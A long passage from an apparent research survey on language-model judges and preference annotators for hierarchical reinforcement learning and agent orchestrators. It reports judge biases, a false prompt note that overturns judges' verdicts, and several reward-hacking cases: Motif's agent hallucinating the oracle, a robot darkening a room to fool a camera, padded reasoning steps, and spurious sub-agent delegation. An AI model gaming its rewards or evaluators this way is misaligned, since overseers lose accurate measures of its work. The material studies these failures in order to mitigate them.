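Text in the prompt can also override the evidence a judge gathers for itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can use tools to check an agent's results against the environment. They added one false note to the prompt, supposedly from an authority that had already screened the result. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judges had collected decisive evidence. Milder instructions can also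 affect judgments, as Motif's reworded prompts showed.

### Evidence from written answers

Most other measurements come from judges of written or spoken answers, and may not apply to records of robot runs. Order bias is common in these judges, but its direction varies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found a bias towards the first answer in all four languages it tested. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the later one. Its answers depended on order for 908 pairs, and it picked the later summary both times on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent answers on only 142 pairs, and picked the later summary both times on 68. A designer therefore can't correct for order bias without measuring it in the particular judge.

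The size of the effect depends on the model and the material. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long answers when the order changed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,120 pairs and found that Llama 3 8B contradicted itself on 76% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%.

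Judges also tend to favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 11.3 percentage points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. For spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias in both language models (17.3%) and human judges (12.9%). *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that length biases judges with image input even more than order does.

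A preference for long answers isn't always an error, since the longer answer may be better. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, removed this ambiguity by padding a good answer with repeated sentences, which makes it longer and worse. In only 40 trials per language, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model picked the padded version 3 times in English (7.5%) and 10 times in Hindi (25%). KC also describes an equivalent test for agents, which pads a run with redundant steps, but reports no results from it. That test would be easy to run with a skill library.

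Some language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers even after controlling for length, though Llama 3 8B underrated its own. A language model that writes a robot's plans and then compares them may favour its own style in the same way, but this evidence covers only text.

Finally, a judge's preferences can form a cycle in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores fits these preferences. If each of them holds in 70% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three items the same score, so the reward is the same as if the judge were indifferent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found cycles in 4 to 8% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with the 25% that coin flips would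 give. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most common when all three answers were of similar quality.

A language model's preferences can be consistent on average but inconsistent on particular inputs. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the judges rated coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle, and for one article, 30% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic. A reward averaged over many tasks could similarly look consistent while the reward for one task is close to arbitrary.

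### What changes when the annotator judges skills

Biased labels may harm a high-level policy more than a flat one, though this claim rests mostly on arguments rather than experimental results.

The annotator often sees a skill's name or summary instead of the behaviour. A bare name can lead it to judge the skill as if it were executed perfectly, and a flattering name may work like Brown and colleagues' false note. If the library's author calls a skill "carry the tray safely", the annotator may give the word "safely" more weight than a log that mentions two broken glasses. Adding a picture may not help, since *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' over-reliance on text to a tendency to overweight how informative an answer is.

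Experiments give mixed results on how much the annotator should see. Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *VARP*, point out that an image of the final state doesn't show how the robot moved. When they drew the robot's path on that image, the accuracy of preferences on MetaWorld tasks rose by about 15 to 20%. But *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared 12 judges with expert labels on more than 1,300 web-agent runs, found that simpler inputs can bring judges closer to the experts. Both results make sense if annotators do best when the input includes the relevant details and little else. For the robot, a short log that always records contacts, spills and breakages may therefore work better than a skill name or a full video.

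Errors may also be more common for some types of skill than others. *PRIMT* (2025) found that a vision-language model's labels were generally more accurate when the two trajectories looked more different, and predicted that text-based labels would be better when the trajectories differed in how events unfolded over time. An image-based annotator might therefore reliably recognise the tidier table but often miss which robot handled the glasses more gently. Treating all its labels as equally noisy would overstate how reliable its gentleness labels are.

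Each choice of skill also commits the robot to many steps, so a biased reward for "take the stack" may affect forty steps before the agent can choose again, compared with one step for a single motor command. Long skills tend to produce long logs, so an annotator with a length bias could favour slow skills.

The same annotator may also supply the reward for every task. If twelve of twenty tasks involve glasses, an annotator that overrates stacks will overrate them in all twelve rewards. With a single annotator, though, a designer who measures the bias once can correct all twelve.

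### Swapping, abstaining and voting

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues found that this worked better than a single random order for stronger judges, reducing the effect of order bias by 17 to 44%. It is less obvious how to handle contradictory answers. *WARP* (2026), which used five judges from different companies, counted them as ties, and the remaining verdicts agreed on the better answer 85 to 100% of the time.

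For a reward model, turning contradictions into ties may achieve nothing. In the loss that Klissarov and colleagues use, a tie counts as half a vote for each item, so two ties have exactly the same effect as two opposite votes. Dropping the contradictory pairs does change the fit. Let g be the true gap between A and B, and let b be the bonus that the annotator gives the first item. If the two answers are independent, then

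P(A wins both orders) / P(B wins both orders) = e^(g+b) × e^(g−b) = e^(2g).

If the designer queries each pair in both orders and keeps only the pairs where the same option wins twice, the order bias cancels exactly. The fitted gap is then twice the true one, so the designer can halve it. With a true gap of 1 and an order bonus of 1.5, A wins both orders in 35% of pairs and B in 5%. The designer has to discard the other 60%, each of which took two queries. *BayesJudge* keeps all the answers and estimates each judge's order bias as a separate quantity.

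Letting the annotator abstain helps only if it abstains when its preference is uncertain. Ovis2 never abstained on two of the MetaWorld tasks and abstained on at most 98 of 10,000 labels on the others, including the tasks where its accuracy was lowest. A preference that changes when the order of the options is reversed is a better sign of uncertainty than an abstention.

Using several annotators reduces random errors. If three annotators are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that panels of models improved consistency by up to 15%. But voting strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. On failed web tasks, a typical judge in Andrade and colleagues' study gave the right verdict 48% of the time. If every run had that chance of being right, a majority of three would be right only 47% of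 the time. In their experiments, voting raised the share of failures caught only from 47% to 48%. Judges from different companies were also too lenient, so a mixed panel would share much of the bias.

Having the model write its criteria before it judges has better support. In Andrade and colleagues' two-step prompt, the judge is shown the task and the initial screen, describes what a good run would involve, and only then evaluates the run. This caught more failures for every model they tested. Feng and colleagues had judges write their own criteria for each question, which reduced contradictions between presentation orders by 16% and violations of a consistent ranking by 11%. Neither method removes the bias, and a model biased toward stacking will presumably include stacking in its criteria.

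### Human labels and uncertainty

The designer can measure a tilt directly by comparing the annotator's choices with human labels. In the stacking example, people pick the stacked run 27% of the time and the annotator picks it 62% of the time. The log-odds are −1.0 and 0.5, so the tilt is 1.5. The designer can then subtract 1.5 from the score of every stacked run. This works only for features that someone thought to check, and labeling by hand can be tedious. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) describes grading long coding sessions by hand as exhausting and error-prone.

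Gupta and Kumar used human scores to estimate how far to trust each verdict by a judge. For every judge and criterion, they found the distance q that covered at least 90% of the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. They treated every score within q of the judge's score as plausible. The width of this range correlated at 0.58 with the judge's actual error across 1,918 verdicts, but the correlation within single criteria ranged from −0.01 to 0.34.

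The correlation is so weak because the method uses the same q for every item, which means the range narrows only where the end of the scale cuts it off. With q = 2, a score of 3 gives a range of 1 to 5, and a score of 5 gives 3 to 5. An annotator that overrates stacks and gives them a 5 would therefore look unusually certain.

Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty have a similar problem. A common design fits several models to the same labels and lowers the reward where they disagree. This should protect the robot in situations that the labels don't cover. But if all the labels favour stacks, all the models will too, and their agreement will be mistaken for low uncertainty. This is an inference, because none of these judge studies trained such a reward model.

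When a trusted task reward exists, the designer can limit the effect of biased labels by using them only for shaping. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, adding the fitted score directly to the task reward interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks, while using it for shaping sped up learning on all five.

### Whose preferences the annotator expresses

Calibrating on human labels assumes that people agree, but they often don't. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% between human annotators in two well-known datasets of written answers. In their own test, people also contradicted themselves on about a third of the difficult pairs. Some of this is carelessness, but some reflects real differences in what people want.

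A single reward model can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the members of a household want the robot to work quickly and the other half want it to work quietly, their pooled choices split evenly and the fitted reward gap is zero, just as if nobody cared. When the groups are unequal, the result can depend on how consistently people choose. Suppose six of ten people prefer speed by a reward difference of 0.5 and four prefer quiet by 3. If everyone always picks their favourite, speed wins 60% of the comparisons. If they choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the six with a weak preference often pick quiet, so speed wins only 39% and the fitted reward favours quiet instead.

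When household members want different things from the robot, a language model asked which run is "better" has to choose between their wishes without being told whose count. Its answer reflects its training and the prompt, in a mixture that no one in the household chose. Asking several models doesn't fix this, because the models are not a sample of the people who live with the robot.

The language of the request may matter too. KC's judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for 63% of English items but 48% of Swahili ones, so a Swahili-speaking owner might get a noisier reward. But the sample was small, and *PRIMEAPE* found more order bias in English than in Urdu or Hindi.

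A designer can at least make the choice explicit by putting the user's stated priorities in the prompt and fitting a separate reward for each user, or by giving the reward model the user's identity as input. Someone still has to decide whether a shared robot should follow the majority, take turns, or refuse to run the dishwasher while anyone is asleep, because more labels can only show how many people hold each view.

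## Reward hacking through combinations of skills

An agent with frozen skills can exploit a misspecified reward only in ways those skills allow. Whether this prevents the worst exploits depends on which combinations of skills are possible and how easily training finds them.

### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the intended objective. In a given environment and for a given set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

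J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and intended rewards are unhackable if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises the proxy while lowering the intended objective.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each triple in the table gives the values of the three rooms in that order.

| Intended value | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
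|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

The first proxy leaves out the kitchen, which is worth no more than either room the proxy includes. The second leaves out two rooms that together are worth more than the attic.

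All four answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies contains all stochastic policies, which may choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The first row shows why. Cleaning everything earns 2 under the proxy and is worth 3, while cleaning nothing earns 0 under both. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy, the same as cleaning nothing, but it is worth 1, as much as cleaning everything a third of the time. A policy between those two, which cleans everything a sixth of the time and nothing otherwise, earns 0.33 under the proxy and is worth 0.5. Switching to it from cleaning only the kitchen therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended value. The same construction works whenever a policy falls at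 different points between the worst and the best under the two rewards.

Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help. Both sets still contain a continuous range of policies, which is enough for the proof to hold.

### Deterministic choice among frozen skills

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every intended reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. Their proof gradually changes the intended reward until two policies that were ranked differently first become tied. No ranking has reversed at that point, so the changed reward is unhackable.

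There are only finitely many high-level policies that always pick the same skill in the same state. With four skills and ten states, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to deterministic choice among frozen skills. Applying the work to skills is an inference, because Skalse and colleagues don't discuss them.

This exception is narrow because the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, and a language model asked for a reward may not write it. High-level policies also usually choose skills at random during training to explore. Their return depends linearly on how often they pick each skill in each state, so the argument about mixtures applies again.

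Unreliable skills cause a similar problem even when the choice is deterministic. Suppose the skill for cleaning the attic works half the time. Choosing the attic then has an expected reward of 0.5 under both the first proxy in the table and the true reward, while choosing the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. This makes the proxy hackable, although it was unhackable with perfect skills.

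The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable pair may never lead to hacking, because training may never pass through the two policies that prove it hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the original definition too restrictive and propose a threshold for the true reward. Under their definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, a proxy that correlates with the intended objective under a reference policy is hackable if

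J₂(best policy under the proxy) < J₂(reference policy).

For a robot that already has a working high-level program, a new reward is hackable if training on it could make the robot perform worse than before. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves that a proxy reward corrected with its feedback method is not hackable in this sense.

### Motif's oracle task

Klissarov and colleagues found a case of reward hacking in Motif, their system for training a NetHack agent on a language model's preferences. In one task, the agent received Motif's preference reward plus a task reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, yet it almost never went past the first level.

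The agent had learned this routine:

1. It stays alive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mould and eats the corpse. It then hallucinates, and monsters appear to it as characters from other parts of the game.
3. It finds another monster and does not attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If the agent survives and is still hallucinating, the monster eventually appears as the oracle.
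5. The environment detects a nearby character that looks like the oracle and declares the task complete.

Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. The agent trained only on the task reward didn't find the trick, and the one trained only on the preference reward played in a way that mostly matched human intuition. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards each produce aligned behaviour separately but produce misaligned behaviour when the agent optimises them together. They explain that the preference reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could use to exploit the task reward.

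On this explanation, the task reward was flawed from the start. The agent trained on that reward alone made no meaningful progress of any kind, so its failure to cheat is little evidence that the reward was sound. The weights support this explanation, since finding the oracle added 500 to the weighted sum, while a new message with a score of 1 added 0.1. A more capable agent might well have learned to cheat from the task reward alone.

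Agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter annotator reached the oracle much more consistently than those trained with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. If they used the same trick, the better annotator produced more hacking, which looked like progress because it raised the success rate.

When the prompt was reworded with nearly the same meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The rewording had shifted some of the language model's preferences, which changed the fitted reward and then the strategy the agent learned. The same rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the game score. Finding that a prompt's wording doesn't matter on one task is therefore weak evidence that it won't matter on another.

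Klissarov and colleagues also closed the loophole by requiring the agent to stand beside the oracle while not hallucinating. With both rewards, Motif still solved this version, though less often. But they could write the new condition only after someone had examined the agent's play and discovered the trick.

Motif combines rewards in a single policy over primitive actions and has no skill library, so extending the lesson to combinations of skills is an inference. But like Motif's preference reward, a skill gives the agent an ability it can later use for a purpose the trainer never considered.

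### Does a frozen library limit hacking?

Suppose the household robot has twenty frozen skills, including carrying a glass to the kitchen, closing the curtains and switching off the lamp. Twelve glasses stand on the table, and the robot gets a reward of 10 once a ceiling camera detects none. Closing the curtains or switching off the lamp alone leaves enough light for the camera to detect the glasses. If the robot does both, the room is dark and the camera detects no glasses, so the robot gets the reward while all twelve are still on the table.

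The library does rule out some hacks. A robot with no skill for reaching the ceiling can't cover the camera, whatever its high-level policy learns. Likewise, under the formal definition, removing policies from a set can never make an unhackable pair hackable. In the oracle task, a library whose skills all attacked nearby monsters would have blocked the trick, because the trick required leaving the last monster alone.

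Named steps also make behaviour easier to inspect, since a person can read "close curtains, switch off lamp" in a log far more easily than several hundred motor commands. But inspecting the library beforehand would miss the problem, because each skill is harmless on its own. The library has only 20 skills, but they form 400 ordered pairs and 3.2 million sequences of five. An engineer should therefore inspect the sequences that training favours, especially those that earn a high reward unusually quickly.

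The argument is weaker for what training finds than for what is possible. An untrained flat agent is very unlikely to cross the room, close the curtains and then find the lamp switch. A robot choosing skills at random does both in its first two choices about once in 200 attempts. Actually clearing the table takes twelve correct choices, so the robot will probably find the trick first.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide some evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that competence can lead to reward hacking. They trained agents on nine misspecified rewards. The true reward dropped in five cases, and in four the behaviour changed suddenly as the model's capacity grew. They varied the model rather than a skill library, but competent skills could have a similar effect by making distant exploits reachable.

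There is better evidence that individually acceptable steps can combine into bad behavior. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes language models that earned a reward for each step of a mathematical argument. Some learned to insert many correct but unnecessary steps, which raised the reward without improving the answers. A high-level policy rewarded for each sensible choice of skill can exploit its reward in the same way, as the robot did when it kept picking up and dropping a cup.

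One remedy is to score a sequence by its worst step instead of the sum of its steps' scores. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that this substantially reduces the problem, but they warn that every added shaping reward gives the policy something else to exploit. Scoring by the worst step would not help with the robot and the curtains, because neither step looks bad.

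Freezing a skill also preserves any flaw it learned from its own reward, although further training can't make the flaw worse. A carrying skill that learned to stack glasses will still stack them, even under a perfect task reward.

A frozen library therefore only partly protects against reward hacking. It rules out hacks that need an ability the library lacks, but it can make the remaining hacks much easier to learn. Neither Klissarov and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues compared training with and without a frozen library on the same flawed reward, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger.

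### Over-optimising a learned reward

When the reward is a model fitted to preferences, hacking often appears as over-optimisation. The fitted reward and the intended objective both rise at first, but then the intended objective falls while the fitted reward keeps rising.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models, using a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against the proxy. They could score the policy with the gold model at any point.

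They tracked how far the policy had moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. This is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new policy is than the original to do what it does. If the original policy picked four skills equally often and the new one always picks the same skill, the KL divergence is ln 4, or 1.39, per choice. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

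R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the initial benefit and β sets the strength of the decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4 and returns to zero when it is about 55. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxy models and more data reduce the problem.

Methods such as DPO, which train directly on comparisons without a reward model, show a similar decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, and that correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. High-level policies trained with DPO may therefore be vulnerable too.

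Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that search for a plan at each step. The planner makes 256 variations on a plan from a cloned policy, which imitates demonstrations, and scores each one with a reward model fitted to preferences. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Gentle search spreads the weight widely, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the top plans. In the main experiments, the planner used the exact simulator, so errors in predicting movement could not explain the failures.

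In one experiment, a reward model learned from 300 comparisons a person made between attempts to open a drawer. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person could decide, and the reward model had 97% accuracy on held-out labels. But searching hard for high reward from this model left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. In one recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

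The problem apparently lay in 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they did this only for the pairs the person had decided. The planner had to choose between very similar plans, and labels on easy pairs gave it little help.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a planner can guarantee when the reward model makes mistakes. Let σ be the standard deviation of those mistakes across N candidate plans. If the planner picks at random among the k plans with the highest scores, its guaranteed gain over an average plan is

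predicted gain − σ√(N/k − 1).

Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5.

| Choice | Predicted gain | Deduction for possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the best 64 plans | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| The single best plan | About 2.8 | 8.0 | About −5.2 |

This is a worst case, and picking the top plan will often do better. On a window-opening task, harder search helped at every number of labels tested. The proof doesn't depend on what the plans contain, so it also applies to a list of candidate skill sequences.

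### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual protection is to subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

For a high-level policy, the reference could be a program or a policy that imitates earlier choices. Suppose the reference picks each of the two room-darkening skills 1% of the time. A policy that always picks both then has a divergence of 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2, from the reference. If the trick earns 4 more reward than clearing the table as the reference would, the penalty outweighs that advantage when β is above about 0.43.

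The penalty would be the same for two skills that the reference policy rarely uses but should use more. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this trade-off in language models, where very strong penalties discourage good and bad departures alike and pull the policy back towards its weaker starting point.

A limit on KL divergence can also fail to detect serious hacking. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still only about 0.007. By the end of training, the answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

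Bakshi and Bose tested a more careful limit on the planner's search. A judge picks the better plan in each of 100 pairs the planner produced, and the planner searches less the more often the reward model disagrees with the judge. The table compares this method's true return and success rate with those of other remedies. In the calibrated row, the judge ranked plans by their true return, which nobody would know for a real robot.

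| Method | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 898 (100%) | 1,111 (100%) | 898 (100%) |
| Hard search | 504 (55%) | 436 (75%) | 216 (0%) |
| Hard search with a cautious ensemble | 801 (100%) | 406 (80%) | 261 (10%) |
| Search limited by 100 ranked pairs | 840 (100%) | 959 (100%) | 852 (100%) |

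In these three tests, the calibrated limit prevented every failure but never outperformed the cloned policy. With the human labels, it allowed no search. It did outperform the cloned policy in a simulated hopping task.

### Separate judges and early stopping

A separate judge helps only if it is applied to the right behaviour. The drawer reward model fitted to 500 labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores correlated at just 0.07 with the true return across the planner's own proposals. A high-level policy's judge should therefore compare the skill sequences that the policy is currently considering, rather than more pairs from the original dataset.

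The judge must also make different mistakes from the annotator. When Bakshi and Bose calibrated the limit with rankings from the person who had labelled the training data, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in all 10. After correcting for the many pairs that the first person had called ties, the drawer also opened in all 10 runs.

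An ensemble of reward models is a weaker check than an independent judge, because models fitted to the same labels can make the same mistakes. The cautious ensemble in the table, which lowers a plan's score where five reward models disagree, worked well for the drawer with synthetic labels but hardly helped with human labels. The models' disagreement understated their true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Liu and colleagues also report that combining reward models doesn't fully eliminate hacking.

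Early stopping requires the same independent measure, since the proxy keeps rising after the true objective has begun to fall. It also helps only if the true objective improves at first. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy was highest at the first of the three early checkpoints, 3% of the way through training. For the drawer and the plate with 500 labels, even gentle search did worse than the cloned policy, so the best choice was not to search. On two simulated walking tasks, performance improved with moderate search and then fell with harder search, so stopping early could have kept some of the gain.

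### Retraining the reward model

New labels on the agent's current behaviour had the largest effect in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiments. They kept the total at 500 labels but used half of them on the planner's own runs. The return from hard search then rose from 504 to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975 and opened the drawer in all 10 runs. This beat the cloned policy and matched the result with 2,000 labels from the original data.

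*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language-model policy trained with a fixed reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper proposes updating the reward model as the policy changes.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model brings diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of collecting preferences, refitting the reward model and training the policy. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for the policy to improve.

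With a frozen library, the new labels would cover the skill sequences that the high-level policy now favours, but they would correct only errors that the annotator can recognise. An annotator that sees only the ceiling camera's image of a dark room may again judge that the table is clear. The skill log or a count of the glasses in the kitchen would give it the missing evidence.

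## Language models that direct frozen sub-agents

Some language-model agents work much like the household robot. One model, the orchestrator, splits a job into subtasks and assigns them to sub-agents, which are usually language models with tools such as web search. The orchestrator is the high-level policy, and each sub-agent is a skill. Assigning a subtask is the high-level action, and the quality of the finished job is the task return. If training changes only the orchestrator, the sub-agents are frozen skills.

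### Where the match is loose

A frozen skill always follows the same policy, but a sub-agent's behaviour depends on its instructions. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes creating a sub-agent as choosing its role, model, tools and a written context or subtask. Freezing the model's weights fixes how it responds to a given prompt, but the orchestrator can write a new prompt each time. The library is in effect as large as the set of possible prompts, so it rules out far fewer exploits than the robot's twenty skills did. For example, the orchestrator could assign a sub-agent the subtask "report that the job is finished".

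Free-form instructions also make the division of work between the levels less clear. An orchestrator can make up for a weak sub-agent by explaining the subtask in more detail, or it can solve the subtask itself and put the answer in the prompt.

The call-and-return loop runs one skill at a time, while an orchestrator may start dozens of sub-agents together and wait for the slowest. Language models are also commonly trained with a discount factor of 1, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey of reinforcement learning for language models. A slow delegation then doesn't reduce the return unless the designer adds a time limit or a penalty for delay.

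### A planner trained together with its executor

Yang, Long and Chang (2026), in *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, train both levels, so their system, CAHL, provides a contrast with frozen sub-agents. A planner reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a complete plan. An executor turns each step into a tool call and can adjust the details as results come back. The planner receives its reward only after the executor has run the whole plan:

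R_h = R_param + R_exe.

R_param counts how many of the correct argument values, such as names and dates, appear anywhere in the plan's text. R_exe scores the planner on current execution by comparing the executor's actions with a reference sequence and averaging the scores. A tool call scores 1 if its name and arguments match exactly, a text reply scores its similarity to the reference text, and a mismatch scores 0.

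In one of the paper's examples, a user named Jerry asks the system to add migraines to his medical profile and gives his password. A planner that had not been trained with its executor wrote only to update the profile with the new symptom, and the executor made up a password. That plan would earn 0. CAHL's plan included the username, the symptom and the password, which earns 3, and the correct call adds 1.

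R_param could also reward copying. A planner that pasted Jerry's request into its plan would get 3 of the 4 points without planning anything. R_exe doesn't penalize skipped steps, because the printed formula divides by the number of actions the executor took, not the number the job required. If a job needs three calls and the plan stops after one correct call, R_exe is still 1. The paper's efficiency analysis counts invalid and repeated calls, but not copied requests or skipped steps, though the latter would at least lower the benchmark scores.

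Both levels start from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. CAHL samples two plans for each request and four executions for each step. The table shows overall accuracy on two tool-use benchmarks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and API-Bank.

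| System | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Single-level agent | 56.96 | 61.81 |
| CAHL's trained executor, no planner | 59.24 | 73.37 |
| Trained planner, frozen executor | 50.34 | 67.50 |
| Frozen planner, trained executor | 53.30 | 73.03 |
| Both trained (CAHL) | 61.10 | 75.54 |

Yang, Long and Chang conclude that training only one level is not enough. But their frozen executor was presumably the original Qwen model, which scored 47.68 and 58.29 on the two benchmarks by itself. If so, training a planner over it raised those scores by about 3 and 9 points, and the totals stayed low because the executor had never learned the task. The study did not test an executor that was trained first and then frozen, which is the case that would interest a designer with a library of good skills.

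The executor also accounts for most of CAHL's advantage. Adding the planner to the trained executor raised the overall scores by only about 2 points, and it lowered accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 20.52 to 18.75.

### Kimi K2.5 and rewards for delegating

Moonshot AI froze the sub-agents when it trained the orchestrator described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The sub-agents come from fixed checkpoints of the model, and the orchestrator treats their outputs as observations. Moonshot's researchers say they did this because training everything together is unstable and because it is hard to decide which agent deserves the credit. Knowing whether the final answer is correct isn't enough to tell whether each sub-agent did its part well.

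However, the researchers changed the skills partway through. To save compute, they began with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones, so what the orchestrator had learned about the limits of the small ones may have misled it for a while after the switch.

The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures the success and quality of the whole job. The r_parallel term rewards creating sub-agents. It counters what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing all the work alone and never discovers that delegating can help.

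A reward for creating sub-agents can encourage the opposite failure, in which the orchestrator starts many of them without meaningfully dividing the work. The report calls this "spurious parallelism" and classes it as reward hacking. The r_finish term rewards completed subtasks to prevent it. The weights on both rewards fall to zero over the course of training.

But r_finish can also reward useless work, because trivial subtasks are the easiest to finish. As an invented example, suppose that starting ten sub-agents gives an r_parallel of 1, r_finish is the share of subtasks completed, and both weights start at 0.3.

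| Behaviour | Chance that the job succeeds | Subtasks finished | Expected reward at the start | Expected reward once λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 50% | None assigned | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Assigns ten hopeless subtasks | 0% | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Assigns ten trivial subtasks | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Works alone and assigns ten trivial subtasks | 50% | 100% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Divides the work sensibly | 70% | 80% | 1.24 | 0.70 |

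At the start of training, assigning ten trivial subtasks and failing the overall task earns more reward than working alone and succeeding half the time. Phasing out the two bonuses removes that incentive. Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses can change which behaviour is best until their weights reach zero.

Phasing them out may not remove a habit the orchestrator has already learned. In the table, an orchestrator that does the work alone ends up with the same reward whether or not it also delegates trivial subtasks, so the reward doesn't discourage useless delegation. An orchestrator that has stopped exploring might also never find the sensible division of work.

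A limit on time provides some discipline. Training and evaluation limit the number of critical steps, which adds up, over all stages of a job,

the orchestrator's own steps + the steps taken by the slowest sub-agent.

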